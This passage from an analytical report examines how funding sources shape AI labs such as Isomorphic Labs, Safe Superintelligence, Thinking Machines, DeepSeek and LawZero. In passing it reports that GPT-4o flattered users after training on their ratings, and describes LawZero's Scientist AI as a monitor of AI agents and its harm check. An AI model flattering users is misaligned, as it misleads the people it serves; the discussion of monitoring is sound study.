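Isomorphic's drugs had not reached patients when the company announced the $5 billion. Hassabis said in 2025 that it would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. In July 2025, Fortune's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions* described the company as preparing for human trials. None had started by January 2026, when Hassabis said in Davos that he expected the first by the end of 2026.

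He later told Endpoints News that he had misspoken about the first date and had meant the selection of a first candidate for preclinical work, the laboratory and animal tests that come before a trial. This may be true, but he let the public believe the first date for many months while the company was raising money.

The second date was slipping by November. Hassabis declined to give a new target but said the regulatory submissions were on track and the company would have more to announce in 2027. Isomorphic had not announced a human trial by the start of December 2026.

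It is unclear how close the first drug is to a trial. The Pharma Letter's profile from earlier in 2026 placed several candidates in the safety studies that regulators require before a trial. In November the company told Bloomberg that it was near preclinical studies for its first cancer programme. Both descriptions rely on the company's own statements, and the later one makes a trial seem further away.

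Hassabis had hoped to cut the discovery stage, which comes before preclinical work, from an average of five years to two. Five years after its founding, Isomorphic has yet to show publicly that it can do this. Counting from the founding is a little unfair, because the company first had to hire staff and build its models, and its first partnered programmes only began in 2024. But rivals have moved faster in the clinic. Insilico Medicine has an AI-discovered drug in a late-stage trial in China, though no regulator has approved an AI-designed drug.

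### A commercial specialism with patient funding

Isomorphic is better protected from its customers than OpenAI or Anthropic. It sells to drug companies rather than chatbot users or programmers. These companies pay for only a small part of its work, and it can develop its own drugs with investors' money. Its contracts are also fairly tolerant of failure. Lilly and Novartis paid at the start and promised much more for eventual success, which is close to the best arrangement for risky research under Manso's theory.

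The drug companies influence Isomorphic more through their data and their choice of diseases. Jaderberg said that the company had built versions of IsoDDE that draw on different sources of data for its partners. In November 2026 it agreed to work on cancer with the drug company MSD, which will contribute its proprietary data (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*). A partner that supplies data Isomorphic can't get elsewhere might have more influence over its models than its payments suggest. Investors in a company worth $50 billion will also want drugs that sell well, and Isomorphic's own programmes focus on cancer and immune disorders, which are both large markets.

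Isomorphic's models clearly differ from those of the chatbot companies, but insulation from commercial demand is not the main reason. Kahn counted dozens of start-ups using AI to look for drugs when Isomorphic began, and drug companies had paid for such work for years. Predicting how tightly a molecule binds is as much a commercial skill as writing code, because customers will pay for it. Other start-ups in the field keep their best models secret for the same reasons.

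Funding from Alphabet and later investors probably had more effect on how broadly Isomorphic worked. A small biotechnology company usually has to concentrate on one or two drugs and get them into trials before its money runs out. Isomorphic spent five years on general models intended to work for many diseases, and had more than 20 drug programmes under way without having tested any in people. Its customers wanted new drugs, but its investors gave it time to build a general method of finding them first. The research became less open as a result. Any biologist could download AlphaFold 2, but only Isomorphic and its partners can use IsoDDE.

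## Safe Superintelligence and its plan to sell nothing first, 2024–2026

Isomorphic Labs had customers from the start, although investors supplied most of its money. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) sought all of its money from investors and planned to have no customers until it had built a superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024, just after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, an AI researcher, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple.

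### One goal and one product

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence called itself the world's first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A straight-shot lab sells no intermediate products along the way. According to i-SCOOP, this rules out releasing models to build revenue, selling a version to businesses, or using a consumer chatbot to pay for research. The founders said that product cycles would not distract their staff and that their business model would insulate safety, security and progress from "short-term commercial pressures".

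The founders did not explain SSI's business model. Hetzner (2024) noted that it was unclear how the company would pay its bills and reward its investors, or whether it would cap their returns as OpenAI did at the time. They also did not say who would hold the voting rights.

The phrase "short-term" leaves room for commerce later. Investors who pay billions for shares in a company with one product expect that product to be very profitable. The founders were therefore promising to postpone commercial demand, not to avoid it for good. Their investors had accepted the wait, but venture capital funds normally commit to one round at a time, which in Manso's theory makes them poor backers of research that may fail for years.

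A lab with nothing to sell might still hurry to keep up with its rivals. SSI planned to advance AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but its founders did not say how they would measure whether safety was ahead.

### Three rounds of funding

SSI announced in September 2024 that it had raised $1 billion in cash. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and NFDG, a fund that Gross ran with a partner, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia, Alphabet Reportedly Back Ex-OpenAI Exec Ilya Sutskever’s AI Startup*.

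In April 2025, sources told Reuters investors had recently valued SSI at $32 billion in a round led by the venture firm Greenoaks. One source said Alphabet and the chip maker Nvidia had also invested. Google had just agreed to sell SSI access to its AI chips (Reuters, *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*). NeoFeed puts the money raised that year at $2 billion. Sutskever largely confirmed these figures in November 2025, when he told Patel that SSI had raised $3 billion in total and had been seeking money at a $32 billion valuation.

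| Date | Official | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | |
| April 2025 | Sutskever later confirmed the $32 billion valuation and a total of $3 billion | $2 billion, including money from Alphabet and Nvidia |
| July 2026 | A "substantial" investment by Nvidia, with no sum given | $5 billion in return for shares |

The three rounds add up to $8 billion. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites the same total from The Economist. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reports $7 billion. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* reports about $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, which would bring the total to $12 billion. Globes and CTech may both have confused the rounds, and $8 billion is the most likely figure.

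SSI has not published a valuation for the Nvidia deal. If it was still worth $32 billion before the money arrived, $5 billion would have bought about 13.5% of the company:

share = 5 ÷ (32 + 5) = 13.5%

The share was probably smaller, since investors had raised the value of most leading AI companies in the meantime.

SSI has very few employees for its funding. CTech put the staff at a few dozen in July 2026, including a research team in Tel Aviv, and Globes reported over 50 a month later. OpenAI had about twice as many when it first opened to outside investors in 2019. Even if each SSI employee cost $2 million a year, 50 would cost only $100 million, which would leave most of the budget for computing.

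### Meta's offer and Gross's departure

Meta, which had tried to buy DeepMind under its old name, Facebook, also tried to buy SSI. Sutskever told Patel that the offer came while he was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, and that he refused it but Gross "in some sense said yes". Gross left for Meta in July 2025, and Sutskever took over from him as chief executive.

Patel raised a common suspicion that a founder would be unlikely to leave a lab that was making many breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that the move had brought Gross a lot of money quickly, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. His explanation is plausible, since Gross was better known as an investor than as a researcher, and a founder of a company without revenue can find it hard to turn shares into cash. But Sutskever also had good reason to prefer an explanation that did not involve the research.

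Sutskever's refusal of Meta's offer is more informative. DeepMind's founders sold in 2014 because they could not grow as they wished without a richer owner. Sutskever had billions of dollars from investors and could turn a buyer down. He evidently also had enough control over SSI to make that decision, although the company has never published its voting arrangements.

### How much research $3 billion buys

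Some rough figures help test Sutskever's claim that SSI's research computing is closer to its rivals' than their total spending suggests. If SSI spent its $3 billion entirely on computing over three years, it would spend $1 billion a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on computing in 2025, a third of the roughly $50 billion it planned for 2026. About half of OpenAI's computing went to inference. Patel cited public estimates, which he didn't name, that cover only experiments.

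| What the comparison includes | OpenAI in 2025 | Multiple of SSI's $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All computing | About $17 billion | 17 |
| All computing except inference | About $8.5 billion | 8.5 |
| Experiments only, on Patel's figure | $5–6 billion | 5–6 |

Sutskever is right that the totals are misleading, since counting only money for experiments removes about two-thirds of the gap between OpenAI and SSI. But OpenAI still had five or six times as much for experiments, and SSI had to pay its staff out of the same $3 billion.

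Sutskever replied that rivals spread their computing over more projects. That would close the remaining gap only if OpenAI split its experiments evenly among five or six projects while SSI spent everything on one. But current and former OpenAI staff told the Financial Times that language models got most of the resources. If those models received 60% of $5.5 billion, that share alone was more than three times SSI's entire yearly budget.

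Sutskever's other, stronger argument is that a lab with a new idea doesn't need the largest computer to prove it. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped build, set off the modern boom in AI and was trained on two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he thought equivalent to about two of today's. AlphaFold 2 also needed little computing compared with large language models.

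Patel objected that researchers recognised the transformer's importance only after it had worked at larger and larger scales. He asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever said SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and anyone else that its work was correct.

His examples are all successes, and each followed many failed experiments. A fair estimate of the cost of finding a new method would include those failures. He also accepted that more computing helps a lab build the best possible system, especially when its competitors use the same method. His argument therefore applies mainly to the early search for an idea, and SSI would need much more money once it had found one.

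### Sutskever's doubts about the straight shot

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still saw the appeal of staying out of the market, where companies join a "rat race" and have to make difficult trade-offs.

Earlier in the interview he had described how product launches might distort research. Companies refine their models with reinforcement learning on tasks that their staff design. He suspected that the staff inadvertently take ideas for these tasks from public tests, because they want a new model's scores to look good on release. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. Such training might explain why models do well on difficult tests but make elementary mistakes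 at work.

He offered this as a possible explanation, without evidence from inside the companies concerned. If he is right, a lab with no launch dates has less reason to train its models for tests. But it also has no users to tell it when a model does well on tests but poorly at most other tasks.

Sutskever gave two reasons why SSI might change its plan. The first was that superintelligence might take a long time to build. The second was that the world benefits from seeing powerful AI in use, because people find it hard to imagine from a description. He said that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on gradual release.

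The practical reason was already pressing because Sutskever expected it to take five to 20 years to build an AI that could learn as well as a person. Even if SSI's spending stayed at $1 billion a year, that would cost $5 billion to $20 billion, roughly two to seven times what it had raised. Unless his forecast was too pessimistic, SSI would have to raise money from investors several more times before it had built the AI they were funding.

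The product Sutskever described would also need customers to finish learning. He compared superintelligence to a very bright 15-year-old who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a mind that already knew how to do every job. Its release would include a period of trial and error at work, so even a straight shot to superintelligence would involve a gradual release.

Commercial demand would presumably influence what such an AI learned. If more hospitals than courts paid to use it, it would gain more experience of medicine than of law. Sutskever expected competition to encourage this specialisation, with one company's AI becoming very good at litigation, for example, and another's at some other complicated work. On his account, a straight shot would protect the search for a method of learning, but customers would strongly influence which skills the AI then learned.

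Patel also asked how SSI would make money. Sutskever said the company was concentrating on research for now and that the answer would "reveal itself". OpenAI took a similar position in 2019, when Sutskever was its chief scientist, and began selling access to GPT-3 fifteen months later.

### What Nvidia received for its investment

On 27 July 2026, Nvidia and SSI announced a long-term partnership that would increase SSI's computing "by an order of magnitude" (Nvidia, 2026), which SSI said would take twelve months. The companies did not disclose how much Nvidia was investing, but a person briefed on the deal told Seetharaman, a Reuters reporter, that it was $5 billion. Two people said the companies had reached the agreement within weeks.

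In *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, Dina (2026) reports that SSI said it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling". This fits what Sutskever had told Patel about testing new ideas on a moderate amount of computing. In Aghion and colleagues' model, this is also when an owner has more to gain from directing the work. Nvidia and SSI still described SSI as having one goal and one product.

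Nvidia got shares in SSI. Before agreeing to invest, it also got what it called "rare access" to the lab's closely guarded research. The two companies will work together on Nvidia's current and future computing systems, using SSI's ideas about where AI is going. Those ideas could be valuable to a chip designer, which has to guess years in advance what calculations its customers will need. But SSI was sharing its secrets with a company that also supplies and talks to most of its competitors. The announcement did not describe any limits on how Nvidia could use what it saw.

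Nvidia's decision is some of the best outside evidence that SSI has found something. Its engineers could judge the work, and it invested after seeing it. But Nvidia can also recover much of its money by selling chips to SSI, as Globes suggested it would. If SSI spent the full $5 billion on Nvidia's chips, and making them cost Nvidia 30% of the price, the investment would really cost $1.5 billion:

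net cost = 5 × 0.30 = $1.5 billion

Nvidia would then need less confidence in the research than an investor who got only shares. This reasoning is weaker if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to another buyer at full price.

A chip maker is in some ways a convenient investor for a lab without products. It has no chatbot for SSI to improve, and it profits from the computing SSI uses for research whether or not the public buys the results. Their interests could still conflict. Globes reported speculation that SSI's method would make language models more efficient, which might reduce the number of processors that large labs buy. Alphabet, another shareholder that sells computing to SSI, also owns a direct competitor, Google DeepMind. Having two suppliers gives SSI some bargaining power, though Sutskever called the Nvidia deal a "big bet" on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform.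 Neither SSI nor Nvidia has said whether Nvidia received a board seat or other decision rights.

More computing may also shorten the time before SSI must raise money again. Suppose SSI had m billion dollars left before the deal, and that the extra computing multiplied its yearly spending by k. Its runway would change by this proportion:

new runway ÷ old runway = (m + 5) ÷ (k × m)

If SSI's spending rose tenfold along with its computing, its runway would be shorter than before unless it had less than about $560 million left. With $2 billion left, a six-year runway would shrink to about two years. Spending may rise less than tenfold, because new chips do more computing for the same money and staff costs need not rise at all. If spending rose fivefold, the six years would become a little over four. SSI does not publish its spending, so these figures are only illustrations, but they suggest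 that Nvidia's money did more to enlarge SSI's experiment than to extend its runway.

### The model expected in August

Dina reported in July that SSI had no plans to sell anything soon. In early August, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026).

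In late August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had access to a new model whose release would be the most important of the year. He did not name it. The AI commentator Andrew Curran repeated an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. People combined these hints with Baker's remark and concluded that the model was SSI's. Globes reported that some experts believed people close to Sutskever were already testing it.

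Baker's and Casado's firms both own shares in SSI, and excitement about a release makes those shares more valuable. Casado's firm also invests in many other AI companies, so his post was weak evidence about SSI in particular.

According to Globes, SSI appeared to have found a way to update a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, while the model reads. An ordinary model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can refer to a document during a conversation but doesn't learn it permanently. Sutskever's interest in continual learning makes the report plausible, but SSI has not confirmed it and nobody has published a test.

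SSI did not release the model in August and had not confirmed a release by the start of December 2026, three months after the date Baker gave. SSI itself had never announced that date, so the delay is only weak evidence of problems with the model.

Globes also reported, without naming a source, that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The claim is believable because SSI's investors had supplied billions of dollars without seeing a product, and one of them had publicly named a month for the launch, which gave the others a reason to ask about it.

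However, Sutskever had given his own reason for releasing a model nine months before these reports, when he told Patel that the public should see powerful AI and that this might change SSI's plans. If SSI does release a model, the terms will be a better clue to its motives than the timing. A free demonstration with no sales staff would fit what he told Patel, whereas subscriptions and business contracts would suggest that SSI needed income or that its investors wanted to see some. Even a free release could mislead, since OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview and began charging for a better version within three months.

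### What SSI seems to be working on

SSI's capability priorities are unusually hard to judge because it has published no research, and for two years its website contained little beyond its mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. Its small staff suggests that it works on far fewer things than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but doesn't show what those things are.

Sutskever said in an interview that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they need far more examples to learn something and are worse at applying it to an unfamiliar situation. He said a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without a teacher grading every action, partly because the learner can sense how well the drive is going.

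AI researchers call the machine equivalent a value function. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps to solve a problem and learn nothing until it receives a grade at the end. A value function estimates along the way whether the attempt is going well, much as a chess player knows that losing a piece was a mistake before the game is over. Sutskever thought value functions would make training more efficient but considered generalisation the more fundamental problem.

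He said he had opinions about the principle that might solve it but could not discuss them in detail, because researchers no longer shared all their ideas freely. Arora and colleagues found that companies do less research when their rivals make use of it. SSI has competitors even though it has no customers, and it has more reason than most companies to be secretive, because an unpublished idea may be its most valuable asset. It has been more secretive than Google DeepMind, which has hundreds of millions of users and still publishes papers on biology and weather.

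Continual learning is not an unusual goal either. Customers would pay for an assistant that learned their work and remembered it, and Jerry Tworek wanted to pursue the same subject when he left OpenAI. Sutskever told Patel that SSI's technical approach distinguished it from other labs. If so, insulation from commercial demand may have affected SSI's methods more than its goal. Outsiders cannot compare its approach with theirs until SSI publishes something or lets them test a model.

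Even if SSI built a successful model, that would not prove it succeeded because the company had no customers. Sutskever helped to create AlexNet and the early GPT models, and might have had the same idea at OpenAI. SSI did at least let him work on it without competing for computing power with colleagues who were improving ChatGPT.

SSI's founders also said they would pursue safety and capability together, and Sutskever told Patel why the two might overlap. He suggested that AI has trouble learning human values and acting on them reliably because it generalises badly. A method that fixed generalisation could then make AI both more capable and easier to trust. He called the questions this raises "still unanswerable". The AI consultant Uri Eliabayev told Globes that constant learning might instead change a model's nature unexpectedly. A developer who tested such a model before release could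 not assume it would behave the same way after a month of use.

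## Research-first start-ups and other patrons, 2023–2026

Several other labs, like Safe Superintelligence, raised money on their founders' reputations before they had anything to sell. Researchers who left OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta started most of them in 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that Liang Wenfeng started in 2023, instead ran for its first three years on money from his hedge fund. LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio started in 2025, relies on donations and government grants.

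| Lab | Founded | Money raised | Main funders | Research bet | First product | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, Accel | AI that people can customise and work alongside | Tinker, October 2025 | Negotiating about $5 billion more |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | $1.1 billion | Sequoia Capital | Learning by trial and error instead of from human text | None | Hiring senior researchers |
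| DeepSeek | 2023 | About $22 billion, all since June 2026 | Liang, Tencent, the battery maker CATL, state-backed funds | Efficient language models | Free models and cheap paid access | Preparing to list its shares |
| LawZero | June 2025 | More than $35 million in donations, and up to C$300 million promised | Charities, Canada, Germany | AI that predicts but has no goals | None | Building a computing centre |

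### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and other OpenAI veterans set up Thinking Machines as a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic uses. Five months later they raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*.

Three months later, the company began selling Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune a free model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, for a specialised task without managing the chips themselves. Thinking Machines was then eight months old. OpenAI had taken four and a half years to start selling access to its models, and Anthropic about two.

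Thinking Machines Lab had just raised $2 billion, so it can't have needed the income from Tinker urgently. Murati's background is a more likely reason for selling it, since she managed products at Tesla and then helped launch ChatGPT at OpenAI. Tinker's customers are mostly researchers and developers, so selling it probably distracts the lab less than running a chatbot would.

In June 2026 Murati described a more unusual project, "interaction models" that take in sound, text and video continuously and respond in near real time without waiting for a prompt. In an interview covered by Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup's A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026), she compared them to a tandem bike and contrasted them with AI that works alone and leaves people behind.

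The lab's larger models look more like other companies' models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced its first general model, whose weights anyone can download. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time, a common way to make a large model cheaper to run. The announcement emphasized programming and the use of software tools. The company trained its successor, Inkling 2 Small, by reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The company admitted that the new model was wordy, formatted text badly and was not fully ready for conversation.

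Programming therefore became a priority within 21 months of the company's founding. This may be partly because code is useful in the lab's own research, as it is at Anthropic. But Thinking Machines gives its models away and earns money when people customise them on Tinker, so it has a good reason to build models for the tasks Tinker's customers care about, and programming is prominent among them.

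The company has also lost many of the people investors were paying for. Its co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in 2025, and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. By June Meta had recruited five founding members. Observer reports that Meta began recruiting them after Murati rejected a $1 billion offer for the company in mid-2025. That price is hard to believe, since investors valued the company at 12 times as much that July. The Russian report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) puts the total losses at a third of the team. Murati also made notable hires, including John Schulman from Anthropic and Soumith Chintala from Meta.

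*Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), another Russian report, attributes the departures to competitors' much higher pay. In Stern's study, biologists accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish. The departing staff may have valued freedom less than those biologists did, the pay gap may have been too large, or they may not have expected more freedom at Thinking Machines than at Meta.

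The departures do not seem to have damaged Thinking Machines Lab's fundraising, though a former OpenAI researcher had guessed they would. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks about at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more. By September the figure was $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half to come from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). In November the venture firm Accel was preparing to lead a $5 billion round, which had not closed by the 9th.

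Thinking Machines will need far more than that. When Nvidia invested earlier in 2026, the lab agreed to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips, starting in 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data centres costs $50 billion to $60 billion, 25 to 30 times what the lab raised in its first round. Renting would spread the cost over several years, but the lab will probably still need either much larger sales or several more rounds of this size. Anthropic's cloud contracts similarly left it dependent on growing sales.

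### Start-ups that still have nothing to sell

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, left Google DeepMind in late 2025 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. By April 2026 the company had raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation without an established product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). Silver has promised to give whatever he earns from the company to charities that save lives, which weakens his own profit motive, but his investors have made no such promise.

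Silver thinks large language models are limited because they learn from what people already know. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and he wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge in general in a similar way. This will be hard because, unlike games, medicine and engineering have no exact rules that would let a computer simulate them perfectly, and no clear winner.

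Silver's answer relies on world models, internal simulations that an agent uses to predict the effects of its actions (The Decoder, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*). The agent would keep correcting its model as it acted, over months or years. Silver set out the approach in an April 2025 paper with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

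Sutton has since started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and must keep changing. Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". If he is right, it would be a similar mistake for a lab to rely too heavily on simulated experience.

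Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills when it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. The published algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network does not gradually lose its ability to learn. That is a different problem from forgetting, so Sutton's claim goes further than the published experiments.

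Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to work on continual learning and founded Core Automation. He says such fundamental research is no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. OpenAI's chief scientist reportedly also had scientific doubts about his approach.

Yann LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is also developing world models. Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers started in 2025, wants AI to plan physical experiments and learn from them, beginning with materials.

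Few of these founders are fully independent of their old employers. Ineffable rents Nvidia chips from Google's cloud business (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). As a supplier, Google has no say in Ineffable's projects, so the company has more independence than DeepMind's founders ever obtained. But Silver now has to pay for chips that Google used to provide. By September he had hired six senior colleagues from DeepMind and elsewhere, whom the company calls "cofounders" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

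### DeepSeek and its founder's hedge fund

Liang co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade shares, and used its profits to start DeepSeek. DeepMind, by contrast, was already a lab when it explored trading as a way to pay for research. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that restrictions on advanced chips were.

He changed his position on outside money in 2026 but kept his stated priorities. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation*, he told potential investors that he put basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit and would continue to release open models. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, says he repeated the AGI goal to them many times in May.

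DeepSeek completed its first outside round in June, raising more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan of it. Other investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. Unlike them, a state investment fund put about $150 million directly into DeepSeek, kept its votes and can sell at any time, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. That was only about 2% of the money, although a Chinese state fund may have influence beyond its votes. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify these terms.

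If the reports are right, DeepSeek got better terms than any other lab described here. A five-year lock-up is close to the long commitment that Manso recommends, whereas Google's letter to DeepMind's directors guaranteed only twelve months.

Four months later DeepSeek went back to investors for about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). It had increased its initial target of 50 billion yuan at least twice, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. It wanted the money mainly for computing. DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, and an analyst quoted in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) expected the leading Chinese models to grow several times larger by 2027.

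A hedge fund could hardly have paid for this. On the assumptions used earlier for DeepMind's trading (a 20% share of profits and a 10% return), High-Flyer would have had to manage 1,500 billion yuan, or about $225 billion, to provide the 150 billion yuan of the two rounds over five years:

money under management = 150 ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 × 5) = 1,500 billion yuan

That is many times the amount High-Flyer manages. Liang's fund could pay for a lab that surprised people around the world in early 2025, but it could not keep the lab competitive as models grew.

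DeepSeek sells access to its models, but its prices suggest that income is not its main aim. In 2026 it made a 75% discount on its V4 Pro model permanent, which left the model's output price about 35 times lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But low prices can also win customers from competitors, and DeepSeek has gained some in the United States and elsewhere. For now, outside money matters more to it than sales.

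A share listing could change that. DeepSeek has hired the bank CITIC Securities to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. Public shareholders can sell on any trading day, and they usually expect regular evidence of growth. Liang could keep control of the votes, as Anthropic's founders have, but he would have to explain low prices and expensive research to shareholders who had not agreed to wait five years.

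### LawZero's donors and its research plan

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, chose a non-profit structure for LawZero to insulate its research from "market and government pressures" (LawZero, 2025). He told the Financial Times that he doubted commercial labs such as OpenAI would stay true to their original missions, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*.

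LawZero started with about $30 million and more than 15 researchers. Its early donors included Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. A grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total above $35 million that August.

The lab is developing Scientist AI, a system that estimates whether statements are true but has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work.

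Software would first convert raw text into statements that distinguish facts from claims. If a website says that a pill cures baldness, the training data would record that the website said so on a certain date, and leave open whether the pill works. A neural network called the Predictor would then learn to estimate the probability that any statement is true, given this evidence. It could also propose intermediate steps, such as a proof sketch, and use them in its estimates.

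Training would never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, which would rule out the most direct way customers influence a model. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, and as a result it flattered them. Bengio and colleagues cite such flattery as an example of what goes wrong when developers reward a model for pleasing people.

Before releasing an answer, the system would use the Predictor to compare the probability of harm if it gave the answer, p₁, with the probability if it said nothing, p₀:

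excess risk = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))

If the chance of harm were 5% with the answer and 1% without it, the excess would be about 1.65. The system would withhold the answer if the excess was above a limit its developers had set.

This check is useless if the Predictor underestimates harm. The paper argues that a dangerous Predictor would have to do so consistently across many related questions, that very few possible networks would, and that nothing in the training favours those few. From these assumptions it proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Most of the doubt concerns the assumption that dangerous networks are rare. If one flaw in the data made the network underestimate many harms at once, such errors might be more common than the paper assumes.

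The paper also gives only a list of requirements for the first step, turning text into labelled statements, and no finished algorithm. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and someone could still build the Predictor into an AI agent that does pursue goals.

Bengio wants LawZero to show that the method works, then persuade donors, governments or AI labs to fund a much larger version. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he says a system that monitors AI agents has to be at least as clever as they are. LawZero will therefore probably need more computing power than donations can buy, as OpenAI did.

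In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. LawZero (2026) said the money would pay for researchers, a computing centre in Canada and an office in Berlin. The full amount would be roughly six times the donations LawZero had announced by August 2025, but it would cover less than two days of OpenAI's planned spending on computing for 2026.

The money also makes the lab harder to describe as insulated from governments. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported both the lab's original promise of independence and a Canadian minister's hope that AI would be built "on Canadian terms". The funders' wishes already seem to have influenced where LawZero puts its offices and chips. There is no sign that they have altered its research, and an independent board governs the lab, but the two governments provide most of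 its budget and could decline to renew it.

### The same skills by other methods

Most of the start-ups are trying to build skills that companies with products also want. Silver, Sutton and Tworek are pursuing continual learning. Like Sutskever, they differ from the large labs mainly in method. Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and Silver wants to do without human data. Their investors have let them pursue approaches that a lab with a successful language model has little reason to try.

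Silver and Sutton held these views long before anyone funded their companies. Silver co-wrote the 2021 paper *Reward is enough* and then worked on Gemini at Google. The money has changed how he can spend his time more than what he believes. It is too soon to know whether his methods will produce different abilities.

DeepSeek and Thinking Machines have mostly developed the same skills in their models as the labs that sell products, including reasoning and programming. DeepSeek's emphasis on efficiency is probably due as much to American restrictions on chip exports as to its funding. LawZero differs most from the commercial labs because it is trying to build AI without the ability to pursue goals, an ability customers increasingly pay for.

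### Investors' deadlines

Venture investors can expose a lab to commercial demand before it has any customers, because they value it according to what they expect customers to pay eventually. Unlike customers, they do not tell the lab which features to build. According to the Russian report on Thinking Machines' new funding round, investors are likely to judge whether the company can keep its staff and whether it will go on developing Tinker for programming.

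Start-ups also return to investors sooner than they need to. Mirendil, which two former AI researchers at large labs lead, started in June 2026 with $200 million and raised another $1 billion in November, according to Rojas (2026), in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*. It probably had not run out of money. In June investors valued it at around $1 billion, and by September it was reportedly discussing $5 billion. If those were the values before the new money, the same $1 billion would have cost the founders half the company in June but a sixth in the autumn:

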